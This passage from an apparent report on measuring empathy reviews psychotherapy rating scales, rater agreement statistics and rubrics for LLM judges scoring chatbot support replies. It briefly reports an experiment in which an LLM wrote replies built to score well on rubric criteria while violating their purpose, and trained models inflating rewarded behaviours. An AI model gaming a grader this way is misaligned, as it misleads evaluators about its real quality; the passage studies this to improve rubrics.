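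Two of these researchers, Charles Truax and Robert Carkhuff, wrote three scales for trained raters, who usually listened to two to five minutes of a taped session:

| Scale | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate Empathy (1 to 9) | Misses even the client's most obvious feelings | Responds to all the feelings that are easy to notice | Responds to the full range of feelings at exactly the right intensity |
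| Nonpossessive Warmth (1 to 5) | Actively offers advice, or shows clear dislike | Cares, but somewhat possessively | Values the client without judging thoughts or behaviour |
| Genuineness (1 to 5) | Says things that plainly differ from what he or she feels | Seems defensive or "professional", without explicit evidence of it | Is freely himself or herself, with words that match feelings |

When Truax and Carkhuff wrote scales for the conditions, they dropped "unconditional" from the name of the warmth scale because they thought unconditionality contributed little to clients' improvement. Yet the top level still requires the therapist not to judge, so the scale combines how much the therapist cares with whether the caring has conditions. The bottom level has a similar problem, because it includes both therapists who openly dislike the client and those who give affectionate advice. Carkhuff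 later shortened the empathy scale to five levels. Scores on the two versions correlated at 0.89, so most findings about one should apply to the other.

### Whether raters could tell the scales apart

Researchers reported very different correlations between the scales for empathy, warmth and genuineness. According to Freire and Grafanaki, an early study by Truax and colleagues found that warmth correlated negatively with both empathy and genuineness. Two reports from 1967 found moderate positive correlations. Another found that genuineness correlated negatively with the other two, and a 1977 study by Barrow found correlations of 0.85 to 0.93 among all three.

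Barrow's correlations are suspiciously high. Across 28 studies, the median reliability was 0.77 for warmth and 0.72 for genuineness. If the errors in the two scores were unrelated, scores with these reliabilities would correlate at no more than about √(0.77 × 0.72) = 0.74, even if warmth and genuineness were the same thing. Either Barrow's raters were more reliable than most, or their errors on the different scales tended to go in the same direction, as they would under a halo effect. Barrow suspected that raters used rules that were not in the scales and that differed between teams, which would also help explain why the studies disagreed so much.

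In *The meaning and reliability of accurate empathy ratings* (1972), Truax defended the empathy scale against its critics. He cited a 1968 study by Shapiro, in which observers rated therapists on 18 pairs of opposites, including understanding–not understanding, accepting–rejecting, genuine–false and good–bad. Accurate Empathy scores correlated at 0.67 with the observers' ratings of understanding, which looks like good convergent validity.

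Two critics of the scale, Rappaport and Chinsky, examined the other correlations in the same data. Accurate Empathy correlated slightly more with the good–bad ratings (0.71) than with the observers' ratings of understanding. This is weak evidence on its own, because the difference is tiny and a therapist who understands people is presumably a better therapist. The stronger evidence against the scale is that the warmth scale (0.87) and the genuineness scale (0.73), which were supposed to measure something else, both correlated more with understanding than Accurate Empathy did. Rappaport and Chinsky concluded that Accurate Empathy reflected a more general quality of the therapist.

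Truax also pointed to correlations with clients' improvement. Langer's 1972 master's thesis, *The Implications for Construct Validity and Rogerian Theory in Three Measures*, cites one of them, a correlation of 0.77 between Accurate Empathy and a combined measure of outcome in 14 patients with schizophrenia. But a general impression that a therapist is good might predict improvement just as well. The thesis also describes a 1958 study by Halkides, who compared ten successful cases with ten unsuccessful ones and found higher empathy, regard and congruence in the successful group. Because all three scores were higher, the comparison cannot show which of them matters, or whether they measure three distinct qualities.

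The critics also disputed the scales' reliability. In many of the studies, raters heard the same few therapists repeatedly. If a rater scores ten excerpts from each of five therapists, but forms an opinion of each therapist at the first excerpt and repeats it, the 50 scores contain only five independent judgements. Rappaport and Chinsky therefore wanted to count therapists rather than excerpts. Beutler and colleagues replied in 1973 by showing that a therapist's empathy scores varied across sessions and patients. This suggested that the scale described a particular pair of therapist and patient, and that researchers could count pairs. An evaluator who rates a hundred replies from each of five chatbots faces the same question about what to count. The replies provide a lot of information about each chatbot, but the evaluator still has only five chatbots from which to estimate how two qualities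 vary together across models.

### Removing the client's words

The top level of the Accurate Empathy scale requires the therapist to match the client's feelings "in their exact intensity", so a rater can't apply it without knowing what the client felt. But in 1966, Truax had four raters score 50 excerpts from five therapists, once with both people's words and once with the therapist's alone, and average scores for empathy and warmth did not differ significantly. The two sets of empathy scores correlated at 0.68. The raters' joint reliability was 0.76 for the full excerpts and 0.66 for the edited ones, so random error alone would have limited the correlation to about 0.71.

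Truax thought this result counted in the scale's favour. He had trained his raters to listen to the therapist as much as possible and not to let the client's words influence them, and the experiment suggested they could do this. Chinsky and Rappaport replied that nobody can judge how accurately a therapist has understood a client without hearing the client. They suspected that the raters were responding to tone of voice, style of speech or some broader trait. Truax's defence concedes much of this, because raters who ignore the client may give consistent scores for an empathic manner, but they aren't measuring accuracy.

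The experiment also had several flaws, which Rennie, Burke and Toukmanian set out to correct in *Counsellor Communication Style as a Determinant of Rater-Perceived Empathy*. There were only five therapists, so the raters might have recognised a voice on the edited tape and repeated their earlier opinion of it. Some raters heard the edited tape first, which might have taught them to concentrate on the therapist. The edited tape also left silences where the client had been talking, so the raters could still tell how much of the session the therapist spent talking.

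Rennie and colleagues had 64 student counsellors each talk for seven minutes with one of nine volunteer clients about a difficulty the client had with someone important to them. An editor removed the clients' words and left a standard gap of three to five seconds between the counsellor's remarks. For half the counsellors, the full and edited excerpts came from the same part of the interview. For the other half, they came from different parts, so that a rater who remembered an excerpt could not repeat its score. Four raters, two from each of two training programmes, used Carkhuff's version of the empathy scale. They had to return the full tape and their scores before receiving the edited tape.

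The correlation between scores for the full and edited tapes was 0.61 when the excerpts came from the same part of the interview and 0.51 when they came from different parts. With 32 counsellors in each group, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The joint reliability of the four raters was 0.65 for the full tape and 0.69 for the edited one, so the correlation could be expected to reach about 0.67 at most. Removing half the conversation again changed the ranking of the counsellors very little.

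The researchers then looked for cues that raters could hear in the counsellors' speech alone. Other raters sorted the counsellors' remarks into types and classified their voices. The table shows how strongly each cue correlated with the average empathy score.

| Cue | Client's words included | Client's words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Open invitations to talk | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Expressive voice | 0.32 | 0.34 |
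| Usual voice | −0.07 | −0.21 |
| Closed questions | −0.21 | −0.26 |
| Interpretation and advice | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Distorted voice | −0.26 | −0.08 |

An expressive voice is energetic and caring, while a distorted one is thin, weak or oddly pitched. Together the six cues accounted for about 31% of the variation in empathy scores on each tape, or about 24% after the usual correction for fitting six cues to only 64 counsellors. Raters therefore seem to have used similar cues whether or not they could hear the client. But the cues leave most of the variation unexplained, and they may be partly legitimate, since a counsellor who invites people to talk may understand them better as a result. Interpretation and advice counted against counsellors more when raters could hear the client. That difference could be chance, but one would expect it if raters sometimes noticed an interpretation that didn't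 fit.

This study has weaknesses. Every rater heard the full tape first, so earlier opinions could have carried over despite the precautions. Agreement between individual raters was poor, with an average reliability of 0.32 for a pair on the full tape. Training in the scale evidently did not give raters from the two programmes the same standard, since those from one gave an average of 1.67 and those from the other 2.35, although all four raters heard the same counsellors.

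A more basic problem is that full and edited scores can correlate highly even when raters pay close attention to the client. If 50 of 100 replies sound understanding but five of those 50 misread the client, raters who see only the replies would score all 50 high, while raters who also see the client's messages would mark down the five. The two sets of scores would still correlate at 0.90, because there were few mistakes to catch. If 25 of the 50 had misread the client, the correlation would fall to 0.58. A deletion experiment therefore shows how far the ranking depends on the therapist's side of the conversation in that sample, but it doesn't show that raters would overlook a misunderstanding if one occurred.

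Other evidence suggests that raters do use the client's words when they have them. Avery, D'Augelli and Danish (1976), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Construct Validity of Empathic Understanding Ratings*, varied how much of each exchange experienced raters heard. The raters tended to score the therapist's empathy higher when they had not heard what the client said first. This is compatible with the high correlations, because a general rise or fall in scores does not affect a correlation. It does conflict with Truax's report that average scores hardly changed, but the difference may be due to his having trained his raters to disregard the client.

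Suppose the user in the exam example had not told their spouse because the spouse was in surgery. Reply B's claim that the user is afraid of telling the spouse would then be a misreading. A rater who saw only the reply would still give it the top score for understanding the specifics, because it connects two details and names a feeling. Avery and colleagues' result gives some reason to hope that a rater who had also read the message would lower the score.

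### Asking the client

Truax and Carkhuff relied on outside raters, but Godfrey Barrett-Lennard thought therapy would depend most on how the client experienced the relationship. In his Relationship Inventory, clients rate how much they agree with statements about their therapist, from −3 to +3. The standard version has 64 statements, 16 for each of four subscales.

There are four subscales rather than three because Barrett-Lennard split unconditional positive regard into two. *Level of regard* is how much the therapist likes and values the client ("is friendly and warm toward me"). *Unconditionality* is whether that regard stays the same whatever the client says or does. For example, a therapist who merely tolerates a client, and would do so whatever the client did, has low but unconditional regard. A therapist who is delighted by the client's progress but cold after a relapse has high but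 conditional regard.

Clients' answers supported this split better than the others. Freire and Grafanaki report a review by Gurman of 16 studies, in which empathy, level of regard and congruence correlated moderately and positively with one another. Unconditionality correlated very weakly with all three, and in one case negatively. Measurement error doesn't explain the low correlations, because the subscales' average reliabilities, 0.74 for unconditionality and 0.84 for empathy, would allow a correlation of up to 0.79 between the two.

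Some of the independence could still come from how hard some statements are to judge. To judge whether "Whether thoughts and feelings I express are 'good' or 'bad' makes no difference" to the therapist's feeling toward them, clients would have to have expressed both kinds and noticed how the therapist reacted. It is much easier to judge whether the therapist "is friendly and warm toward me". A later factor analysis by Cramer did find four factors matching the four subscales, although half the statements did not clearly belong to a single factor.

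Truax and Carkhuff had played down unconditionality because they thought it did little for clients. It is the easiest part of Rogers's theory to separate from the rest, but if they were right, it adds little to a prediction of which clients will improve.

Clients and outside raters could rate empathy differently because they were different people or because they answered different questions. In Langer's own study, 24 clients at a university counselling centre rated their therapists' empathy on the Relationship Inventory. Two judges rated the same therapists from tapes, one using the inventory and the other using the Carkhuff scale. The clients' scores were related to those of the judge who used the inventory, but neither set of scores was related to the Carkhuff scores. The clients' scores were related to three of the six outcome measures, and the judges' scores were related to none.

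This pattern suggests that the instrument mattered at least as much as the rater. But the evidence is weak because each instrument had only one judge, both judges had low reliability, and clients who felt better may have rated their therapists more generously.

### Later scales and the return to one score

Some researchers responded to the failures of the Truax scales by defining empathy in smaller, more concrete pieces. In the early 1980s Robert Elliott and colleagues developed the Response Empathy Rating Scale for rating single remarks by a therapist. Its components include whether the remark addresses the client's feelings, adds something the client has not said, and encourages the client to explore further. These components resemble EPITOME's division of empathy into emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations.

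Five raters agreed well on most components, with reliabilities between 0.75 and 0.91. But when the researchers analysed the correlations, the components reduced to two factors, which they called "depth and expressiveness" and "empathic exploration". The scores therefore supported splitting empathy, but into fewer parts than the rubric did. The researchers also had 28 clients watch a video of their session and say how understood they had felt at particular moments. For single remarks, the raters' scores correlated with the clients' reports at only 0.10 to 0.27. When the researchers combined remarks into longer episodes or whole sessions, the correlation for the total score rose to 0.42. A developer who scores individual chatbot replies may likewise learn less about how a user feels than one who scores whole conversations.

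Jeanne Watson's Measure of Expressed Empathy began with 22 items covering what therapists said, how their voices sounded and how they looked. The total did not correlate significantly with clients' scores for empathy on the Relationship Inventory. Watson and a colleague then kept the nine items that did correlate with those scores, and the new total correlated at 0.66. The improvement is hard to interpret because the researchers chose the items and tested the new total on the same 20 clients, so some items probably correlated by chance. Keeping only the items that predict one outcome also tends to leave items that resemble each other, which makes researchers less likely to find several dimensions.

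*Development of the Therapist Empathy Scale* (Decker, Nich and colleagues, 2013) built on Watson's work and introduced a nine-item scale covering affective, cognitive and attitudinal aspects of empathy, as well as attunement to the client. Raters scored 315 sessions by 91 therapists in a trial of training in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. The raters agreed closely, with reliability of 0.87 to 0.91. Although the scale was meant to cover four aspects of empathy, the analysis gave some support to a single factor.

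The scale's *internal consistency*, or how well its items agree with one another, was also very high. Researchers usually measure it with Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r̄*, and equal variation in each item,

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄).

Decker and colleagues report an alpha of 0.94 for nine items, which implies an average correlation of about 0.64 between items. Alpha is a poor test of whether a scale has one dimension, because it rises with the number of items. Twenty items with an average correlation of only 0.19 would have an alpha of 0.82. But an average correlation of 0.64 makes four clearly separate aspects unlikely. Either the aspects of empathy do go together in these sessions, or raters who found a therapist empathic marked the therapist up on everything, and alpha would be equally high in both cases.

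Decker and colleagues also tested whether the total score correlated with other measures as expected. It correlated at 0.50 to 0.69 with how fully and how competently therapists used the basic skills of motivational interviewing, and between 0.05 and −0.33 with behaviour that the method discourages. These results help to show that the total measures something relevant, but they are not evidence about the four aspects separately.

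Patients' ratings also tend towards one dimension. Bikker, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2015) tested the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure with nurses in *Measuring empathic, person-centred communication in primary care nurses*. The measure asks patients to rate ten aspects of a consultation they have just had, from poor to excellent. According to *Assessment of empathy by simulated patients*, the measure's developers associate the first six items mainly with affective empathy and the rest with its cognitive and behavioural sides. Yet *Perceived Relational Empathy and Resilience in People with Spinal Cord Injury* describes an Italian version in which a single factor accounted for about 75% of the variation in answers, with an alpha of 0.96. Patients who leave a consultation feeling well treated apparently give high marks on every item.

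Some later researchers stopped splitting observed empathy. One widely used coding system for motivational interviewing has a single 7-point empathy rating, meant to record the rater's "all at once" impression of the session. *Rate My Therapist* used this system on 200 counselling sessions and reported a reliability of 0.60 for the rating. That is lower than the figures for the nine-item scale, but the studies used different raters and sessions, so the number of items may not be the reason. If it is, extra items are useful for making a total more reliable, even when they are too similar to report separately.

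### Cognitive and affective empathy

The most common way of dividing empathy today is by what happens in the empathic person. *Cognitive empathy* is understanding another person's perspective, and *affective empathy* is responding emotionally to what they feel or being concerned for them. A skilled con artist may understand his victims well and feel nothing for them, while someone else may burst into tears at a friend's bad news without grasping why it is bad. *Professionalism and Empathy Assessment in Undergraduate Medical Students* (Rejjal, 2026) adds *empathic behaviour*, the visible actions through which people communicate empathy.

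Davis (1980) objected that questionnaires covering both thought and feeling usually added the answers into one score. Two people with the same total might then behave quite differently, depending on whether they understood others or were moved by them, and nobody could estimate the effect of either quality or of the two combined. Davis's Interpersonal Reactivity Index has separate scores for perspective taking, concern for others, personal distress at other people's suffering, and fantasy, the tendency to imagine oneself into stories. Personal distress is worth scoring separately because it could make people less helpful. For example, someone who can't bear to hear about another person's failure may change the subject.

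The Jefferson Scale of Empathy, the most common self-report measure in Rejjal's review of 35 studies of medical students, gives a less clear result. It asks people who work with patients, or are training to, how far they agree with 20 statements. *Profiles of GPs with high and low self-reported physician empathy* lists three subscales: perspective taking (ten statements), compassionate care (eight), and walking in the patient's shoes (two). Among the 296 students in *Brazilian version of the Jefferson Scale of Empathy*, perspective taking and compassionate care correlated with each other at about 0.6. Walking in the patient's shoes correlated with the other two at only 0.15 and 0.16.

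Judged by correlation alone, the third subscale looks like the most successful split. Unreliability can't account for its low correlation with compassionate care, although having only two statements leaves plenty of room for error. In *Surgical Clinic Nurses' Empathy Levels and Attitudes Toward Patients with Disabilities*, it had the lowest alpha of the three, 0.71, compared with 0.86 for perspective taking and 0.76 for compassionate care. But even if its reliability were only 0.5 and that of compassionate care were 0.8, correcting for error would raise their correlation from 0.16 to about 0.25.

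The wording of the statements is a likelier explanation. Agreeing that it is difficult for a physician to see things from the patient's perspective lowers the empathy score. In the Brazilian study, this statement received the lowest score of all 20, at 3.97 out of 7, while the statement that patients feel better when physicians understand their feelings received the highest, at 6.55. A student who works hard to see things as patients do might well agree that it is difficult. The subscale may therefore measure how hard people think empathy is rather than how empathic they are.

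The wording may affect the other two subscales as well. Some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. The scale's developers explain in *Exploration and confirmation of the latent variable structure of the Jefferson scale* that they balanced this out by writing ten statements where agreement suggests empathy and ten where it suggests a lack of it. The ten positive statements appear to make up the perspective-taking subscale, and the ten negative ones the other two. If so, someone who agrees with everything will score high on perspective taking and low on compassionate care. Some of the gap between the two subscales would then come from how readily people agree with statements.

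Wording can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the two negatively worded subscales should have correlated more with each other than with perspective taking, which is positively worded. In the Brazilian data they correlated at 0.16, while one of them, compassionate care, correlated with perspective taking at about 0.6. The habit of agreeing would tend to lower the correlation between oppositely worded subscales, so compassionate care and perspective taking may be more closely related than 0.6 suggests. A researcher could test the effect of wording by writing positive and negative statements for each subscale, as Barrett-Lennard did, and checking whether the statements still group by subject.

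Balanced wording carries its own risk, because raters may take a statement meant as criticism for praise. *Clients in Simulated Teletherapy via Videoconference Compensate for Altered Eye Contact* used Barrett-Lennard's empathy subscale, in which agreeing that the therapist understands from "an objective, detached point of view" should lower the score. Clients kept treating that statement as a compliment, so the researchers dropped it. If clients had misread several statements in the same way, the answers to those statements could have formed a factor that looked like a new part of empathy.

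### Who is in a position to know

Self-reports, clients' ratings and observers' ratings use different information. Rejjal found that they only partly agreed and argued that they should complement one another.

| Who scores | What they can judge | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| The therapist or doctor | Their own attitudes and intentions | The wish to look good, and limited self-knowledge |
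| The client or patient | Whether they felt understood in this encounter | Their expectations and the nature of the problem |
| An observer | What people said and how they said it | An overall impression, leniency, and not knowing what the client felt |

Langer reports that in Rogers's large project with hospitalised patients in Wisconsin, observers' and patients' ratings of the therapist's empathy correlated at 0.71 at the start of therapy but only 0.38 by the end. Therapists' ratings of their own empathy correlated with the observers' ratings at −0.53 at the start and 0.02 at the end. So at first, observers tended to give lower ratings to therapists who rated themselves higher. The initial agreement between patients and observers was unusual, since Freire and Grafanaki list several studies from the 1960s that found no significant correlation between patients' and observers' ratings.

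An alternative to ratings is to ask a therapist to predict how the client will answer a questionnaire, then count the correct predictions. This seems to measure accuracy directly, which the Truax scale failed to do, but the psychologist Lee Cronbach pointed out in 1955 that people can predict correctly for reasons other than understanding the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* gives examples. Someone who believes that Harvard graduates are self-confident may predict a Harvard graduate's answers well from the stereotype alone. Two people who both tick the middle of every scale will also match perfectly, even if they understand nothing about each other.

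An LLM judge that scores a transcript is in the observer's position. It can assess whether Reply B connects the exam with the spouse, but it has to infer whether the user felt understood. If users' ratings disagree with the judge's, the judge may still be right about the text.

### Which splits survived

Among the parts of Rogers's conditions, unconditionality has the strongest case for being separate. A client can notice whether a therapist's regard changes, which is different from noticing how warm the therapist is. Exploration also separated from the rest of expressed empathy in Elliott and colleagues' data. Raters can see whether a remark encourages the client to say more, and the experts Kumar and colleagues studied agreed much more about explorations than about interpretations. Both splits gave raters something different to look for in each part.

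By contrast, observers who scored empathy, warmth and genuineness often had to infer all three from the same few minutes of the therapist's speech. The definitions differed, but the evidence largely overlapped. An expressive, caring voice, for example, is plausible evidence for each quality. None of the studies showed consistently that observers could score the three separately. The qualities may still be separate in therapists, since a therapist can be fond of a client and misunderstand them, but observers may not be able to tell from a short excerpt.

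The split between cognitive and affective empathy has better support in self-reports, where people can draw on their own thoughts and feelings, than in ratings by patients and observers. Even in self-reports, the Jefferson scale's results depend partly on how its developers worded the statements. Questionnaires about people don't justify using the same split to evaluate chatbots, because someone rating a reply sees only its words. Ratings of "understands the specifics" and "acknowledges feelings" are more likely to separate if the test includes some replies that are warm but mistaken and others that are accurate but cold.

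## Writing dimensions that raters apply in the same way

Raters from two training programmes gave the same counsellors quite different scores for empathy, even though the raters worked from written definitions. Better wording can prevent some of this disagreement. An evaluator has to turn each part of a virtue into a question about a transcript, describe what earns each score, and check that raters understand the question in the same way.

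### Measuring agreement

The percentage of replies on which two raters agree can be misleading. Suppose each rater marks 5 of 100 replies as dismissive, but their choices overlap on only one. They still agree on 92. Raters who each picked five replies at random would agree on about 90.5, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.16. In *ES-MemEval* (2026), a benchmark for long-term emotional support, an LLM judge gave exactly the same score as people for 86.7% of one model's dialogues, but weighted kappa was 0.19. People had given nearly all the dialogues high scores, so a judge could match them often without telling good dialogues from bad ones.

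The most common form of weighted kappa squares the gap between two scores, so a gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one:

κ_w = 1 − (average squared gap on the same reply) / (average squared gap expected by chance).

The gap expected by chance is the average squared gap between every score from one rater and every score from the other, whichever replies they belong to. For example, one rater gives five replies the scores 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 and another gives them 0, 1, 1, 2, 1. Their average squared gap is 0.4 and the gap expected by chance is 1.2, so κ_w = 1 − 0.4/1.2 = 0.67. If the second rater had given the last reply a 0 instead of a 1, the two would still agree exactly on three of the five replies, but κ_w would fall to 0.29.

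Krippendorff's alpha is similar, but it can handle any number of raters, even if some of them skip replies. It calculates chance disagreement from all the scores, regardless of who gave them. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement. With squared gaps, alpha for the original five replies is 0.70.

### Experts, crowdworkers and language models

Kumar and colleagues used these statistics to compare 21 rating questions from four frameworks. They took 50 conversations from each framework's dataset, 200 in all. In each conversation, one side describes a problem and the other tries to offer support.

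| Framework | Conversations | What the questions cover | Levels | Mean expert kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Crowdworkers discuss an emotional situation | Empathy, relevance, fluency | 5 | 0.41 |
| EPITOME | Reddit posts about mental health and replies to them | Emotional reactions, interpretations, explorations | 3 | 0.46 |
| Perceived Empathy | Written replies to a stranger's personal story | Whether the person would feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen; emotional support, practical advice, effort | 7 | 0.60 |
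| Lend an Ear | Chats with an LLM playing someone with a problem at work | Validating emotions, encouraging elaboration, demonstrating understanding; unsolicited advice, self-oriented replies, dismissing emotions | 5 | 0.55 |

The experts were three of the study's authors: two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Each gave 1,050 ratings after reading only a brief overview of the frameworks. Experts who practised together would probably agree more. The median kappa between experts was 0.58, but it varied widely from question to question:

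| Question | Between experts | Experts and LLM | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Self-oriented replies | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Effort | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
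| Interpretations | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Fluency | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The LLM was Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted with guidance on empathic communication and three examples that experts had scored. Its median kappa with the experts was 0.60, slightly higher than the experts' agreement with one another. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers compared the LLM with the median of three experts' scores, which contains less random error than one expert's scores and is therefore easier to match. The LLM tended to agree with the experts on the same questions where the experts agreed among themselves (the two sets of kappas correlated at 0.67). Dismissing emotions was an exception, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better on it, with kappas of 0.11 and 0.14.

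Crowdworkers had a median kappa of 0.33 with the experts across the 21 questions, although the paper's discussion gives 0.20. They gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 questions. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated emotions or demonstrated understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. The EPITOME crowdworkers had received up to an hour of training, but that didn't solve the problem.

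Questions with high agreement could still overlap in what they measured. The researchers calculated a variance inflation factor for each question, which shows how well the other scores in the framework predict its score. A factor above 10 means that they predict more than 90% of its variation. All three questions in Empathetic Dialogues exceeded 10, as did eight of the nine in Perceived Empathy, the framework with the highest average agreement. When experts agree on whether a reply would make someone feel "understood", "affirmed" and "seen", all three ratings may reflect the same impression.

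### Asking about what raters can see

Kumar and colleagues attribute high agreement to clear markers in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. This fits most of the results, but not all. Raters can't see how much effort someone put into a reply, yet the experts agreed well about it (0.66), perhaps because they all relied on length. Fluency is a property of the text, but it had one of the lowest kappas. Agreement was only 0.43 on the question about demonstrating understanding, even though it names a behaviour, paraphrasing. Naming a behaviour helps if raters have little left to judge once they find it, but raters who find a paraphrase still have to decide how much understanding it shows.

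Asking about intentions can lead raters to give the writer the benefit of the doubt. When one supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts called it dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone experiences. One crowdworker agreed, but three others counted it as validation, understanding and encouragement to elaborate. Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers often reason that "it's the thought that counts".

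Even for people, good intentions are a poor guide to what they write. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, 968 people tried to support an LLM that played someone in trouble, and their self-reported empathy was unrelated to the empathy they expressed in writing. An evaluator should therefore replace "Does the chatbot care about the user?" with a question such as "Does the reply express concern for the user?" The instructions in *What Users Cannot See* generalize this by requiring judges to find explicit evidence in the text and not infer intent, history or context they haven't seen.

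### Scoring faults separately

Lend an Ear has three questions about merits and three about faults. If a rubric covers only merits, a reply can improve on every dimension while developing faults that the rubric doesn't measure.

This happened in an experiment by Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*. They trained small language models to give emotional support and had an LLM judge score the replies on the six Lend an Ear dimensions, from 1 to 5. One training method rewarded the model for using many kinds of support in the same reply, as well as for overall quality. These are the results for the larger of their two models:

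| Dimension | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Validating emotions | 3.78 | 4.12 |
| Encouraging elaboration | 1.64 | 3.23 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 3.20 | 3.61 |
| Unsolicited advice | 2.01 | 2.70 |
| Self-oriented replies | 1.08 | 4.23 |
| Dismissing emotions | 1.05 | 1.09 |

All three merits improved, but the model also began to talk about itself a lot. Without the fault questions, the rubric would have measured only the improvement.

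*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* calculates its total by subtracting the faults from the merits, which can hide the problem again. A supporter who scores 5 on everything and one who scores 1 on everything both get a total of 0. The first offers warm attention along with unwanted advice and dismissive remarks, while the second does almost nothing.

Ratings of rare faults need extra care because a few disagreements can greatly reduce kappa. *What Users Cannot See* divides each rating into two steps. The rater first decides whether the behaviour occurs (the *gate*) and, if it does, chooses a severity from 1 to 4. An evaluator can then tell whether raters missed a fault or noticed it but disagreed about its severity. This distinction mattered for "endorsement", which includes agreeing with a user's unproven beliefs about other people. When both clinically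 trained raters had marked an instance of endorsement, the majority of lay raters detected it only 60% of the time.

### Newer evidence on the same questions

Zhan and colleagues had a different LLM, gpt-oss-120b, rate the same 50 Lend an Ear conversations. It scored each of the supporter's turns separately, using examples written for each dimension. Averaged over each conversation, its scores had a weighted kappa of 0.58 with the experts' median. This suggests that an LLM other than the one Kumar and colleagues used can apply the six questions reasonably well, but Zhan and colleagues did not test it on new conversations.

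In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026) applied EPITOME's three dimensions to transcripts of real therapy sessions. They added a fourth, reflection, for restating or building on what the client said. Three students with a background in psychology attended workshops where they reviewed the definitions, practised rating and discussed the results. They then rated 50 remarks on each dimension.

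The study reports an *intraclass correlation* (ICC), another measure of agreement. The version it uses describes the average of several raters, so it is higher than the agreement between individuals. For *k* raters, the value for a single rater is

ICC₁ = ICC_k / [k − (k − 1) ICC_k],

which is roughly comparable with weighted kappa.

| Dimension | Average of three people | Single person (calculated) | LLM and people |
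|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Interpretation | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Reflection | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Emotional reaction | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

Exploration was again the easiest dimension to rate consistently. The students were more consistent on interpretation than the experts in the earlier study, whose median kappa was 0.29, but less consistent on emotional reactions, where the experts reached 0.53. The students' training may have given them a common standard for interpretation, but the transcripts also differed, so the comparison can't show that training was the reason. It does suggest that interpretation can be rated consistently.

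### Writing anchors and choosing levels

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) proposes five checks for a criterion that an LLM judge will use. The criterion should measure a single behaviour, and its scoring conditions should not contradict one another. A judge should be able to apply it using only the prompt, the response and any context supplied. It should also give concrete conditions for high and low scores and make clear when it applies.

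An anchor works best when it includes an example that differs from the next level's example in only one respect. *What Users Cannot See* does this fairly well in its scale for how firmly a reply endorses the user's view of someone else's motives. "It really does look like they weren't prioritizing your needs there" scores a 2 because it is tentative. "They clearly don't respect you" scores a 3 because it presents a guess as a fact. Replies at the top level are certain about both the other person's motives and the future.

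Other anchors in the same rubric conflict with its gates. To rate "esteem support", a judge first decides whether the reply says anything positive about the user's worth, character or effort, or about its own relationship to them. If so, the judge chooses a severity, but level 1 means that the reply makes no attempt to express warmth. A judge who follows both instructions can never use level 1. The lowest level for "emotional validation" covers both a brief sympathetic phrase and an attempt to invalidate the user's feelings. Its example, "You're probably overreacting a bit", is invalidating, so a judge who follows it would record a fault as a small amount of validation.

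There is no ideal number of levels. Experts agreed more on average about Perceived Empathy, which has seven levels, than about EPITOME, which has three. In the therapy study, raters found it harder to be consistent on reflection, which had two levels (present and absent), than on exploration, which had three. These comparisons involve different questions, so they don't show that more levels are better, but they do show that cutting levels won't fix an unclear question. A sensible limit is the number of levels for which the evaluator can write clearly different examples. If nobody can write a reply that deserves a 4 but not a 5, raters will have to invent the difference.

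### When the easiest behaviour to count is not the virtue

Evaluators who keep only the rating questions with the highest agreement may reliably measure something less important. For example, raters may agree on whether a chatbot asked a question, but this doesn't show whether it understood the person, since it can ask without understanding the answer or understand without asking.

In Zhan and colleagues' study, for example, the most successful training method raised the smaller model's score for encouraging elaboration from 1.55 to 4.84 out of 5, but its score for demonstrating understanding rose only from 2.50 to 3.10. Replies from human supporters averaged just 1.62 for elaboration. The trained model's questions may well be useful, but scoring near the maximum on every turn doesn't make it a better listener than those people, because someone who has just answered three questions may want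 a response to what they said. The judge scored each turn separately, so it could score a fourth question as highly as the first.

Countable behaviour is also easy to fake. Roy and colleagues had an LLM read each criterion and try to write responses that would score well while violating the criterion's purpose. With the original criteria, 46.4% of these attempts succeeded. After revisions such as stating what should not earn credit and capping the score of responses with a serious fault, the success rate fell to 36.0%, but agreement between judges (alpha) barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519.

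Experts can also agree with one another but disagree with the person who needed support. Six of the Perceived Empathy questions are about how a reply would make that person feel. The experts' median kappas on these questions ranged from 0.55 to 0.65, but their median kappa with the person's own ratings was 0.11, compared with 0.33 for crowdworkers. Part of the gap may come from how people used the scale, because recipients mostly chose 5, 6 or 7 out of 7 and a consistent difference in generosity lowers weighted kappa. Crowdworkers may have come closer because they were generous too. Even so, evaluators can't assume that experts' agreement with one another shows whether users feel understood.

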